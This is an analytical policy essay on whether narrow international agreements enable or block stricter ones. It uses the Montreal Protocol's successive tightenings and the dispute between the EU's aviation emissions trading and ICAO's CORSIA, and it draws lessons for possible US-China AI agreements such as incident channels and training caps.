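Officials can acquire a similar interest, as when ICAO defended its own aviation scheme. The staff of an incident channel would probably welcome a broader agreement that gave them more to do, but they might resist one that handed AI safety to a new international body and made them redundant.

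### Consensus rules and exclusive agreements

When a text needs consensus, the least willing member limits how ambitious it can be. The political scientist Arild Underdal called this the law of the least ambitious programme. *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (Hovi and Sprinz, 2006) cites a database of international environmental regimes in which the formal rules require unanimity or consensus in 47 per cent of cases, but the parties decide this way in practice in 79 per cent.

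A weak treaty does not by itself prevent stronger action. Suppose each of the five states discussed earlier would make the cut it is willing to accept even without a treaty. These cuts range from 10 to 50 per cent and average 30. The states then agree by consensus on a treaty that requires a cut of 10 per cent. If this is a minimum, the states willing to cut more can still do so, and the average stays at 30 per cent. If the treaty also has an exclusivity clause that forbids further measures, all five cut by 10 per cent.

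An exclusivity clause is a stronger barrier to stricter measures than an argument that existing rules are sufficient, because it makes those measures a breach of the agreement. The dispute over Europe's carbon price on flights is partly about whether ICAO's wording does this. An AI testing agreement could have the same effect if it made joint tests the only condition a government could place on the release of a foreign model. Neither government could then require its own licence for such models without breaking or renegotiating the agreement.

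Consensus can also make a weak text hard to replace. If the existing agreement continues until everyone accepts a change, any party that prefers the existing terms can block the change. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf called this the joint-decision trap. But, as Hovi and Sprinz point out, the same rule protects strict measures. Any permanent member of the UN Security Council could have vetoed the sanctions on Iraq in 1990, but no single member could lift them afterwards. A strict AI treaty would be similarly hard to weaken, although a party could still withdraw.

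Reluctant states do not always get their way. Britain was the least ambitious member in European talks on pollution from large combustion plants in the 1980s. Other governments isolated it by compensating its former allies, and it eventually made concessions even though the decision required unanimity. Some treaties avoid the problem by voting. Members of the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species, for example, can change its main lists of protected species by a two-thirds majority.

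Underdal later limited his law to parties whose participation is indispensable. The Kyoto Protocol, for example, came into force without the United States. A training cap could hardly work unless both the United States and China joined, and in a two-party agreement neither can be outvoted. One government could still compensate the other for accepting a cap, but it might have less to offer if the two had already settled the easier issues.

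### Effort that moves elsewhere

A rule on one activity makes the alternatives it doesn't cover more attractive, so an agreement can achieve less than it appears to. If governments limited the computation used in training, developers might spend more on running finished models for longer. If an agreement required civilian laboratories to report accidents but exempted military ones, risky work might move to the military laboratories.

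This shift could also block broader rules if the activity outside the agreement grew into an industry able to oppose them. According to Baldwin, the European customs union probably shrank the sector that competed with imports in manufacturing but enlarged it in agriculture, which strengthened the interests behind higher farm tariffs. An AI agreement could likewise weaken opposition to limits in the area it covered and strengthen opposition elsewhere.

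### When there was little to block

The main reply to the blocking arguments is that a narrow agreement can block broader limits only if they might otherwise have happened. If the strong rule in the earlier example had a 0.05 chance instead of 0.5, the public would expect only 5 from waiting for it and at least 30 from the narrow deal, so it would gain even if the deal ruled out the strong rule completely. With these figures, the public cannot lose from the narrow deal if the strong rule's initial chance is below 0.3.

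Companies would also have no reason to forestall a strong rule with less than a 0.2 chance of passing, because the narrow deal would cost them at least 20. When companies offer a deal that is expensive for them and brings them no other benefit, they probably think the strong rule has a serious chance of passing.

Paul Krugman made a similar reply about trade in 1991. In the passages Baldwin quotes, he argued that the GATT's problems were so deep that it would probably have done little better without regional deals, and that the Uruguay Round of negotiations, then under way, had clearly failed. The round ended successfully in 1994, so Krugman was wrong to treat the general deal as lost. But people who feared that regional deals would destroy it also had reason to reconsider, since it succeeded while those deals were spreading.

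For AI, this reply is persuasive if a training cap has almost no chance of passing with or without an incident channel. But a small annual chance can add up over the life of an agreement. If a cap had an independent 5 per cent chance of passing each year, it would have about a 40 per cent chance of passing within ten years. A narrow deal that blocked the cap for all ten years could therefore leave the public worse off, whereas a deal that expired after two years would put at risk only the roughly 10 per cent chance of a cap passing in that time.

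## The Montreal Protocol from 1987 to today

People who expect narrow agreements to grow usually point to the Montreal Protocol. Its parties made it stricter or broader at seven meetings between 1990 and 2016. New science and commercial interests also pushed governments toward these changes, so the sequence alone doesn't show that the early limits led to the later ones. The treaty still leaves out some large sources of ozone damage.

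### How the first controls came about

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers put in spray cans, refrigerators and foams, would drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone. The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, but for years this narrow rule did not lead to broader limits. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced in 1980 that it was considering limits on the remaining uses, but it let the plan lapse after Ronald Reagan took office. World production rose again in the 1980s as those other uses expanded.

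The first international ozone agreement, the Vienna Convention of 1985, restricted no chemicals. NOAA describes it as a framework to support research, information exchange and future protocols. Of the ozone agreements, it most resembles the US-China incident channel. But the governments that signed it already intended to go further. After failing to agree on controls, they passed a resolution asking the UN Environment Programme to resume the talks and aim for a protocol by 1987.

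Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, and it entered into force on 1 January 1989. It covered five CFCs and three halons, which are bromine compounds used to fight fires. Developed countries had to freeze their consumption of the CFCs at the 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut it to 20 per cent below that level from mid-1993 and 50 per cent below from mid-1998. They also had to freeze their consumption of the halons from 1992. Developing countries that used little of these chemicals could wait ten more years.

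The parties could weaken the 1987 Protocol as well as strengthen it. Its last step, which raised the required cut in CFC consumption from 20 to 50 per cent, would apply unless two-thirds of the parties, representing two-thirds of consumption, voted to cancel it.

### Adjustments and amendments

The protocol has two procedures for change. The first, adjustment, tightens the controls on a substance that the treaty already lists. A party proposes an adjustment, and the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's permanent staff in Nairobi, circulates the proposal at least six months before the parties meet. The parties must try to reach consensus, but if they fail, a two-thirds majority can adopt the proposal. In 1987 that majority also had to represent half of the parties' total consumption, which gave the United States and the European Community great weight. The parties later replaced this condition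 with a requirement for separate majorities among developing and developed countries.

An adjustment normally takes effect six months after official notice and binds every party, including any that voted against it. A government that objects can opt out only by leaving the treaty. The parties have always reached consensus on adjustments, so nobody knows how they would have treated an outvoted member. The threat of a vote may still have made reluctant governments more willing to compromise.

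An amendment adds a new substance or a new kind of duty, and it binds only the states that ratify it. If governments designed a cap on AI training the same way, they could lower its threshold by adjustment but would need an amendment to extend it to deployment.

The parties used both procedures in London in June 1990. The adjustment took effect for all parties in March 1991. The amendment took effect in August 1992, after 20 ratifications, and at first applied only to the states that had ratified it. The parties phased out the five original CFCs by adjustment, although summaries, including NOAA's, often attribute the CFC phase-out to the amendment.

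Later meetings dealt with three more kinds of chemicals. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) are transitional substitutes that, weight for weight, destroy 88 to 98 per cent less ozone than CFC-11, one of the original five CFCs. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) contain no chlorine or bromine and do not destroy ozone, but most are strong greenhouse gases. Methyl bromide is a fumigant that farmers use on soil and crops. Dates in the table are for developed countries unless otherwise noted.

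| Meeting | Adjustment | Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| London, 1990 | Five original CFCs and three halons: phase-out by 2000 | Ten more CFCs and carbon tetrachloride, out by 2000; methyl chloroform, out by 2005; the Multilateral Fund |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | CFCs, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform: phase-out by 1996; halons by 1994 | HCFCs, out by 2030; HBFCs, a minor bromine family, out by 1996; methyl bromide, freeze from 1995 |
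| Vienna, 1995 | Methyl bromide: phase-out by 2010; slightly lower cap on HCFCs; firm dates for developing countries | None |
| Montreal, 1997 | Methyl bromide: phase-out by 2005, and by 2015 in developing countries | Licences for imports and exports; ban on methyl bromide trade with non-parties |
| Beijing, 1999 | Tighter limits on extra production for developing countries' needs | Bromochloromethane, out by 2002; controls on HCFC production as well as consumption |
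| Montreal, 2007 | HCFCs: phase-out about ten years earlier | None |
| Kigali, 2016 | None | HFCs: cuts of 80 or 85 per cent |

Methyl bromide shows how the two procedures work together. A 1992 amendment added it to the treaty with only a freeze. In 1995 the parties set a phase-out date by adjustment, and in 1997 they used another adjustment to bring that date forward by five years. Only the ban on trading it with non-parties needed another amendment. HCFCs followed a similar course, but more slowly. In both cases the parties first accepted weak limits on a substance, then tightened them by adjustment, which required no new ratification.

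Adjustments can also loosen a rule slightly. In 2018 the parties let developed countries use their small remaining HCFC allowance for a few more purposes, such as servicing fire-suppression equipment.

### Panels, money and trade

The treaty requires expert assessments at least every four years, and adjustments must be based on them. One panel covers atmospheric science, another the environmental effects of ozone loss, and a third, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, examines substitutes and their costs. In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), Edward Parson gives the technology assessments much of the credit for the treaty's rapid strengthening. Engineers from the companies that used the chemicals took part, partly to learn from one another, and kept finding uses that industry could give up sooner than governments had assumed.

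Theory suggests that a joint fact-finding body like this could help a narrow agreement grow. It had an advantage that an equivalent body for AI might lack, because the engineers were looking for ways to keep making refrigerators and circuit boards without CFCs, and their employers gained if they succeeded.

The London Amendment created the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' extra costs of complying. An executive committee with equal numbers of members from developed and developing countries runs the fund. The UN's environment, development and industrial agencies and the World Bank carry out its projects, according to the World Meteorological Organization's article *Expanding the Watch*. The first budget was $160 million for three years, with up to $80 million more if large developing countries joined the protocol. China and India had stayed out in 1987, but China joined in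 1991 and India in 1992.

The treaty also penalises states that stay outside. From 1990 its parties could not import the original CFCs and halons from non-parties, and from 1993 they could not export to them. A further ban covered products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. A non-party could avoid these measures by showing that it met the treaty's controls. The pressure to join grew with membership, because a non-party that exported refrigerators lost another market each time one of its customers joined.

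The same measures brought states into the later amendments. A state that had not ratified the amendment covering a substance could count as a non-party for trade in that substance. By the end of 2014 every party had ratified the four amendments from London to Beijing, so the amendments bound all of them, as the adjustments already did. For the Beijing amendment, this took fifteen years.

### What each step did for the ozone layer

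The controls agreed in 1987 were too weak to protect the ozone layer. In NOAA's projection without a treaty, the combined amount of ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere reaches nearly ten times its 1980 value by the mid-2050s, and harmful ultraviolet radiation at the ground roughly doubles by the middle of the century. Full compliance with the 1987 controls slows the rise, and the London rules slow it further, but the projected amount begins to fall in later decades only under the Copenhagen decisions of 1992. The measures agreed in 1997, 1999 and 2007 make it fall faster.

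*Estimates of ozone depletion and skin cancer incidence to examine the Vienna Convention achievements* (Slaper, Velders and colleagues, 1996) compares projected skin cancer incidence in the United States and north-western Europe with and without the early steps. Incidence would quadruple by 2100 without restrictions and double under the 1987 text alone. Under the Copenhagen rules, the increase would peak at almost 10 per cent around 2060.

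Human emissions of ozone-depleting substances fell by almost 80 per cent between 1987 and 2022, according to NOAA. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that the last full scientific assessment, from 2022, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The executive summary of the next assessment is already out, and the full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

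The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence of how well the treaty is working. The hole of September 2026 was the largest in a decade, at about 27 million square kilometres, because an unusually strong polar vortex prolonged the ozone loss. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, estimated that it would have been 2.6 to 5.2 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their 2000 peak. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) also reports that researchers now expect the hole to recover by the 2070s.

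### How much of the growth the treaty caused

The later steps mattered a great deal for the ozone layer, but governments might have taken similar ones without the 1987 treaty.

New scientific evidence is the most obvious rival explanation for the phase-out. Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported the ozone hole in May 1985, but nobody had established its cause when governments signed the protocol. The first results from an aircraft expedition came out on 30 September 1987, two weeks after the signing, and strongly implicated chlorine from CFCs. In March 1988 a panel organised by NASA reported that ozone was also thinning over the populated northern latitudes. Findings like these would have created strong pressure for a phase-out even without a treaty.

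The behaviour of DuPont, the American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, supports this reading. On 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote to three US senators that the evidence did not justify a dramatic cut in CFCs. On 24 March, nine days after the NASA panel reported, DuPont announced that it would stop making them altogether. The new evidence changed the company's position, which the treaty had not done in the six months it had existed.

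Substitutes are a less convincing rival explanation, because their development depended on regulation. DuPont looked for alternatives in the 1970s and largely stopped around 1980, when controls began to seem unlikely. In 1986, with international talks under way, it said substitutes could be ready in about five years if there was a market for them. Customers had little reason to pay more for a new chemical while the old one was legal and cheap, so only controls, or the expectation of them, could create that market.

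That expectation also came from a lawsuit over CFCs that the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, had brought against the EPA. The settlement required the agency to decide on new rules in 1987. DuPont therefore faced possible national limits that would bind it but not its foreign competitors. An international agreement was better for the company than national limits, and a phase-out was better still once it had substitutes to sell.

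The United States also had good reason to act alone. In 1988 the EPA estimated that the protocol would bring the country about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly from avoided skin cancer deaths, at a cost of about $21 billion. If the United States made the same cuts alone, it would still gain about $1.4 trillion, or some 65 times the cost. In *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, Murdoch and Sandler (1997) examined CFC cuts by 61 countries in the late 1980s and concluded that the protocol may have formalized cuts that governments were already prepared to make. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom raise this objection against treaties in general, and it seems largely right for the richer countries in the protocol's first years.

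It explains much less about countries that had little interest in acting. China and India joined only after the other parties offered money. In 1995 Russia said it could not stop producing CFCs by the 1996 deadline. The other parties restricted its exports of the chemicals and tied foreign aid to a timetable, and the last Russian factories stopped production in 2000. It is hard to see how this would have happened without a treaty.

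The treaty probably also made the rich countries respond faster and more uniformly. After the findings of 1988, these countries already had a review due, panels at work and a procedure that could bind all of them within nine months of a decision, so they did not have to negotiate a new agreement from scratch.

There is little sign that the weak first text prevented stricter limits later. The United States entered the talks seeking cuts of up to 95 per cent and accepted 50 per cent. Less than three years later the parties agreed to phase out the same chemicals completely, so any delay the compromise caused was short.

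The 1987 Montreal Protocol is a limited guide to most narrow AI agreements because, unlike them, it restricted the dangerous product itself, though only partially, and imposed losses on companies that did not adapt. DuPont's interests changed because it stood to lose its CFC sales and could sell substitutes instead. An agreement to report incidents would leave AI developers' products and profits unchanged.

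### Kigali: a new purpose and the same industries

By 2009 the treaty had created a new problem, because industry was replacing CFCs and HCFCs with HFCs, which warm the climate. Micronesia and Mauritius proposed an HFC amendment that spring, and the United States, Canada and Mexico followed with a joint proposal. Several governments, including India's, objected that greenhouse gases belonged under the climate treaties. Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed in June 2013 to work together on reducing HFCs, but the parties took three more years to reach agreement, in Kigali.

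HFC consumption was by then growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year, mainly because of the phase-out of the older chemicals and the spread of cooling equipment, according to *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), the Ozone Secretariat's briefing note for the tenth anniversary. The parties were therefore dealing with a problem that their own treaty had partly caused. The note bases the legal justification on the Vienna Convention, which obliges states to protect health and the environment against adverse effects, including changes in the climate that affect the ozone layer.

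The practical argument was probably stronger. The climate treaties count emissions, which for HFCs means leaks from hundreds of millions of appliances. The Montreal Protocol instead controls production and consumption, so it deals with a small number of chemical manufacturers and importers. Substitutes also existed for many, though not all, uses of HFCs.

Kigali also departed from the treaty's usual two groups of countries. Most developed countries began cutting consumption in 2019 and must cut it by 85 per cent by 2036. Most developing countries froze theirs in 2024 and must cut it by 80 per cent by 2045. A third group, which includes India and several Gulf states, starts in 2028 and has until 2047 to cut consumption by 85 per cent. According to the Secretariat's note, the amendment would avoid more than 80 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent by 2050 and up to 0.5°C of warming by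 2100. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) reports that the 2022 scientific assessment gave a range of 0.3 to 0.5°C.

The Kigali Amendment widened the treaty's scope from the ozone layer to the climate, but the treaty still regulated the same industries and came no closer to regulating coal or oil. The companies that made and used HFCs had made and used CFCs, their engineers already sat on the treaty's panels, and officials could extend licensing systems they already ran. DuPont and Honeywell had developed newer refrigerants with much less effect on the climate, so stricter HFC rules would enlarge the market for these products. Pahle and colleagues' model of policy sequences would predict easy growth here, because earlier steps had already lowered most of the barriers.

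By mid-November 2026, 176 of the protocol's 198 parties had ratified the amendment, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. The other 22 included Algeria, Iran, Iraq, Kazakhstan, Qatar and Ukraine. Tehran Times' *MOP38* reports that Iran's delegation said US and Israeli attacks on the country's infrastructure had delayed its ratification. From 2033, the parties must ban trade in HFCs with states outside the amendment, which gives the remaining countries a practical reason to ratify soon.

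Implementation has begun well. According to the Secretariat's note, almost all parties have met their first targets, and world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. The Multilateral Fund has approved first-stage plans for 91 countries, worth $174.5 million. But the requirements so far have been easy. Most developing countries have only had to freeze their HFC production and consumption, and their first cut, of 10 per cent, comes in 2029.

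Funding for developing countries has fallen. The technology panel estimated that they would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029, as allAfrica reported during the parties' meeting in Kigali in November 2026. The parties agreed on $695 million, of which $335 million is unspent money from earlier periods, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The previous three-year package was a record $965 million, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). The Secretariat describes the new sum as adequate, though it is little more than half of the panel's lowest estimate.

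### Where the growth stopped

The treaty still does not control nitrous oxide, its most obvious omission. Ravishankara, Daniel and Portmann (2009), in *Nitrous Oxide (N₂O)*, calculated that nitrous oxide emissions were already doing more damage to ozone than those of any other single substance, and expected this to continue throughout the century. Most human emissions come from farming, mainly from nitrogen fertiliser and manure. Unlike the refrigerants DuPont could replace, nitrogen has no simple substitute that a company can sell to farmers, and environment ministries have little authority over agriculture. In November 2026, fourteen campaign groups asked the parties to act on nitrous oxide and other emerging threats, according to KBC's *Civil society calls for increased funding to implement Kigali Amendment*.

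Other gaps date from the original text. The treaty's definition of production excludes chemicals that factories use up as feedstock, the raw material for other products such as plastics. The drafters assumed that almost none would escape. The 2022 assessment found larger emissions than expected, and Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports new research suggesting that feedstock chemicals and space debris could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade. The parties must report how much feedstock they make and trade, but the treaty does not limit these amounts. It also leaves out chlorine compounds that break down within months, such as the solvent dichloromethane. NOAA estimates that these short-lived gases supply about 4 per cent of the chlorine entering the stratosphere.

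The treaty met more resistance when it extended to methyl bromide, which was used in farming. The phase-out allowed exemptions for critical uses where growers had no feasible alternative. Developed countries were supposed to stop using methyl bromide in 2005, but the United States obtained exemptions for that year equal to more than a third of its 1991 consumption, largely for crops such as strawberries and tomatoes. These exemptions have since become very small, although the treaty's experts were still assessing requests in 2024, according to a document list from the Ozone Secretariat. A separate exemption, for fumigating goods in quarantine and before shipment, has no limit and no end date. NOAA counts this use among the remaining sources that hold back the ozone layer's recovery.

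The treaty's reporting system also failed to detect a serious violation. Montzka and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, used air measurements from remote stations to show that CFC-11 emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25 per cent, after 2012, when reported production was close to zero. Rigby and colleagues (2019) then used stations in South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half or more of the increase to eastern China, where investigators had found foam manufacturers using the banned gas. The Chinese government acted against producers and users, and by 2019 global emissions were back near their earlier level. The parties could correct the violation once they knew about it, but they found out only because scientists outside the reporting system happened to be measuring the air downwind.

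A similar discrepancy now exists for HFC-23, a by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22 and one of the most potent greenhouse gases the treaty controls. Factories report emitting much less of it than scientists infer from atmospheric measurements. According to the Ozone Secretariat's account of the November 2026 meeting, the parties encouraged one another to share HFC-23 data voluntarily and asked for more analysis. They could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations in regions that have few, or on stronger licensing and measures against illegal trade. They will discuss licensing and illegal trade again in 2027.

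## CORSIA and the European carbon price on international flights

In aviation the strict rule came first, unlike under the Montreal Protocol, whose parties began with weak limits and tightened them. In 2008 the European Union passed a law that put a carbon price on every flight to or from its airports. It suspended most of that law in 2012, four years before governments agreed on CORSIA, and has renewed the suspension several times since. Here the broader measure was already law, whereas most claims that a narrow agreement blocked a broader one concern a measure nobody ever wrote.

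### The 2008 law and its suspension

The EU emissions trading system (ETS) limits total emissions from the industries it covers and makes each company surrender one allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide it emits. A 2008 law added airlines from January 2012. It covered all flights into and out of the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. It counted emissions from the whole journey, so an airline flying from Los Angeles to Frankfurt would have needed allowances even for the fuel it burned over the United States.

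Foreign governments objected that Europe was taxing activity outside its borders. American airlines sued, but the EU's Court of Justice upheld the law in December 2011. China then forbade its airlines to take part without official permission, and Airbus complained that Beijing was holding back aircraft orders. The US Congress passed an act that allowed the transport secretary to bar American airlines from complying, and Barack Obama signed it on 27 November 2012. The European Commission, the EU's executive, had already given way on 12 November, when it proposed to "stop the clock" on flights between the EEA and most of the rest of the world so that ICAO could negotiate a global measure.

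The exemption has always had an end date, and the EU has always extended it.

| EU decision | Years exempted | The global scheme at the time |
|---|---|---|
| April 2013 | 2012 | Talks at ICAO, no agreement |
| April 2014 | 2013–2016 | ICAO had promised to design a scheme by 2016 |
| December 2017 | 2017–2023 | Governments had agreed on CORSIA in October 2016, but it had not started |
| May 2023 | 2024–2026 | CORSIA's pilot phase, in which airlines owed nothing |
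| Proposal of July 2026 | 2027–2028, then long routes only until 2032 | The Commission finds CORSIA too weak |

In 2014 and 2017 legislators acted only after the previous exemption had run out. If they had done nothing, the wider law would have applied again, so its supporters lost even though the legal default favored them. They also lost a compromise that the Commission proposed in October 2013, which would have priced only the part of each flight inside European airspace. Governments and the European Parliament dropped it the next spring.

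### What an airline owes under CORSIA

CORSIA, the Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation, sets no limit on emissions. Airlines must buy and cancel credits from projects that cut emissions elsewhere, and only for part of what they emit on routes between two participating countries. Until 2032 the calculation is

credits owed = airline's emissions × (sector's emissions − baseline) ÷ sector's emissions,

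where the sector means all airlines on the participating routes.

In a hypothetical example, the sector emitted 400 million tonnes on these routes in 2019 and has now returned to exactly that level. The baseline is 85 per cent of 2019 emissions, or 340 million tonnes, so the sector is 60 million tonnes over. That excess is 0.15 of its emissions, so an airline that emits 2 million tonnes a year on these routes owes 300,000 credits. ICAO's actual factor for 2024 was about 0.154.

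The number of credits an airline owes does not depend on how its own emissions have changed. A carrier emitting 2 million tonnes would owe the same 300,000 credits whether it had doubled or halved its emissions to reach that level. From 2033 an airline's own growth will count, but only for 15 per cent of the calculation.

The baseline has changed twice. The 2016 resolution set it at average emissions for 2019 and 2020, and then the pandemic grounded most of the world's aircraft. If emissions on these routes had fallen to 160 million tonnes in 2020, that average would be 280 million, and the airline in the example would owe 600,000 credits. In June 2020 the ICAO Council, the agency's governing body of 36 states, switched to 2019 emissions alone for the first three years. On that baseline the airline would owe nothing. In 2022 the ICAO Assembly, which includes all member states, set the baseline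 at 85 per cent of 2019 emissions from 2024.

That last change makes CORSIA half as demanding as the original formula would have become after the pandemic. But CORSIA is still a little stricter than governments expected when they agreed to it in 2016, because they assumed 2020 would be a normal year.

CORSIA's pilot phase ran from 2021 to 2023. The first phase covers 2024 to 2026, according to IATA's *Position Paper on the 2026–2027 Review of the EU Emissions Trading System* (2026). The second runs from 2027 to 2035, according to ICAO's *CORSIA Newsletter June 2026* (2026), and ICAO's *CORSIA Newsletter May 2026* (2026) gives 2027 to 2029 as one compliance period within it. The 85 per cent baseline has applied since 2024, but airlines have until 31 January 2028 to cancel their credits for the first phase. An article on the legal news site Mondaq (2026) dates the baseline from 2028. This is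 probably a confusion with the cancellation deadline.

During the pilot phase, emissions on participating routes stayed below the 2019 level, so the factor was zero every year. Ten years after governments agreed on CORSIA, no deadline requiring airlines to cancel credits has passed yet.

### The same airline under the European system

On routes within the ETS, the airline would need an allowance for each of its 2 million tonnes. *EU Aviation between Crisis and Climate Policy* (Brazzola, 2026), a paper for the German foreign policy institute SWP, gives recent prices of €66 to €93 for an allowance and $10 to $22 for a CORSIA credit. At those prices, the airline's allowances would cost €132 million to €186 million, and its 300,000 credits $3 million to $6.6 million.

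The incentive to cut emissions differs even more. An airline that cuts a tonne of CO2 saves a whole allowance on a European route, but only about 0.15 of a credit on a CORSIA route. That fraction is worth between $1.50 and $3.30, too little to justify buying cleaner fuel or a newer aircraft.

CORSIA does better on coverage. According to ICAO, the number of participating countries grew from 88 in 2021 to 130 in 2026. The American Action Forum (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that the United States is among them. Brazzola estimates that the scheme covers around 60 per cent of international aviation emissions, because it still excludes routes to Russia, India, Brazil and China. The ETS covers around 64 million tonnes a year on European routes, and including every departure from the EEA would add roughly 80 million.

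The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) puts the CORSIA baseline at about 500 million tonnes a year, which implies nearly 590 million tonnes of international emissions in 2019. If emissions are about the same now, 60 per cent coverage and a factor of 0.15 mean that airlines must offset roughly 53 million tonnes a year worldwide. Europe could price more emissions than that by covering its own departures, and could charge several times as much per tonne. But part of CORSIA's total comes from routes such as Tokyo to Los Angeles, which Europe could never cover.

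The quality of the credits is in doubt too. The Brussels campaign group Transport & Environment, or T&E (2026), says most of those now on sale come from accounting adjustments that a UN review team did not accept as real reductions. T&E has an interest here because it campaigns for the wider European price. But by Brazzola's figures, supply is also short. Credits for about 32 million tonnes are available to all participating countries together, less than the estimate above for a single year.

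In Europe, an airline that surrenders too few allowances pays a fine of €100 a tonne, adjusted for inflation, and still owes the allowances. ICAO cannot fine anyone. Each government has to write CORSIA into national law and choose its own penalties, and T&E says that China and the United States have not done so.

### The proposal of July 2026

When the EU renewed the exemption in 2023, it required the Commission to report by 1 July 2026 on whether ICAO had strengthened CORSIA in line with the Paris climate agreement, and whether participating countries accounted for more than 70 per cent of international aviation emissions. If not, according to Mondaq, the Commission had to propose extending the ETS to departing flights "as appropriate". Euronews (2026) reported in June that the ETS would then probably cover all departing flights from January 2027.

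The Commission concluded that CORSIA had not met the criteria, according to the trade publication GreenAir News. Yet on 17 July it proposed only a limited extension of the ETS. In 2027 and 2028 the ETS would still cover only flights within the EEA and departures to Britain and Switzerland. From 2029 to 2032 it would also cover departures to airports within 5,000 kilometres of Frankfurt. That radius includes Istanbul, Dubai and Riyadh, as Clyde & Co's *EU-ETS* (2026) points out, but no airports in the United States.

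The distance is measured from Frankfurt to the destination, whatever the length of the flight. A flight from Madrid to Dubai covers more than 5,600 kilometres but would still need allowances, because Dubai is about 4,840 kilometres from Frankfurt.

A good deal remains outside the extension:

- flights arriving from beyond Europe, apart from private business jets;
- departures to the Americas' main hubs, India, China and Japan;
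- departures to the least developed countries and small island states on the EU's list;
- departures from the EU's outermost regions to most countries outside the EEA;
- routes to airports where departures from the EEA produce less than 15,000 tonnes a year, and operators with very low emissions.

The Commission's stated reason for the radius is that passengers could avoid a carbon price by changing planes outside Europe. Someone flying from Lyon to Singapore can connect in Frankfurt or Istanbul. The airline now needs allowances for Lyon to Frankfurt but not for Lyon to Istanbul, which favours the Turkish hub. If Europe priced all departures, the airline would also need allowances for Frankfurt to Singapore, and Istanbul's advantage would grow. The radius would largely remove that advantage, because the carbon price would apply to both short first legs and to neither long second leg.

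The line is also convenient because it spares the two countries that fought hardest in 2012. According to Exame's *Nova regra da UE para aviação cobra emissões* (2026), which cites the *Financial Times*, the Commission's first plan covered all departures, but its own transport, industry and trade departments resisted, partly because they feared trade retaliation. CNA's *EU reforms carbon market under pressure from industry* also mentions strong pressure from airlines and says some governments, including France's, were reluctant.

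T&E estimates that the extension would bring about 21 million tonnes of emissions a year under the carbon price. It calculates in *EU takes half-hearted step towards taxing international flights* that 47 per cent of European aviation would still escape a carbon price, and that governments would forgo about €4.2 billion in revenue.

Airlines on the new routes would have to pay under both systems, so the Commission would let them deduct their CORSIA spending from their ETS bill (Mondaq, 2026). For example, an airline might emit 1 million tonnes flying from Europe to the Gulf and have to buy 150,000 CORSIA credits at €15 each, for €2.25 million. With ETS allowances at €75, that sum is worth 30,000 allowances, so the airline would surrender 970,000 instead of 1 million, at a cost of €72.75 million. It would pay €75 million in total, the same as under the ETS alone and about 33 times the cost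 of CORSIA alone.

By 1 July 2032 the Commission would assess CORSIA again, using the same two criteria. If CORSIA met them, the Commission would propose limiting the ETS again to flights within Europe and to a few neighbouring countries. If it did not, the Commission "may consider" covering all departures. The 2023 law required the Commission to propose wider coverage if CORSIA failed, so the new clause would be weaker on expansion.

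Neither criterion concerns price. Participation could pass 70 per cent simply because China, India, Brazil and Russia are due to join in 2027, although the Financial Times' *What new EU rules mean for the aviation industry* (2026) calls participation by American and Chinese airlines uncertain. The requirement to strengthen CORSIA in line with the Paris Agreement is harder to meet, but it is open to interpretation. A somewhat stricter CORSIA might therefore replace the ETS on the routes to Turkey and the Gulf, even if it were still far cheaper.

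### Where the proposal stands

Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, decide on the proposal as equals. In June, before the proposal appeared, France, Czechia, Finland, Greece, Luxembourg and Poland circulated a note, the Council of the EU's *Publication of the ETS Aviation Commission's evaluation report* (2026), in which they defended the existing split between the ETS and CORSIA as a "carefully calibrated balance". These six countries are too few to block a law by themselves, but two of them are among the larger member states.

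The Council agreed its position on a separate carbon market change on 23 September and was still examining the July package, according to The Brussels Times' *EU makes critical shift on surplus carbon allowances in landmark deal* (2026). GreenAir News reported that Parliament's lead negotiator, the German conservative Peter Liese, had earlier opposed covering all departures. That does not show whether he would support a 5,000-kilometre limit. Neither institution appears to have voted on the aviation part of the package by late November.

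The institutions aim to agree by the end of March 2027, three months after the current exemption expires. Legislators could still renew the exemption retrospectively, as they did in 2014 and 2017, because airlines do not have to surrender allowances for 2027 until September 2028.

### The "only global" measure

ICAO responded on the day of the proposal. It objected mainly on the grounds that CORSIA is "the only global market-based measure" for carbon dioxide from international flights. ICAO's Assembly adopted that wording in 2019, saying it was meant to avoid a patchwork of duplicate national and regional schemes. ICAO also warned that airlines might pay twice for the same emissions and that a regional price would break up the global effort.

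The warning about double payment is weak if the deduction works as the Commission describes. The wording is harder to judge. Its literal meaning is that no other *global* scheme exists, which is true and forbids nothing, but its stated purpose makes it look like an exclusivity clause. Read strictly, such a clause would also prohibit the price that Europe already charges on international flights within Europe, such as Paris to Rome.

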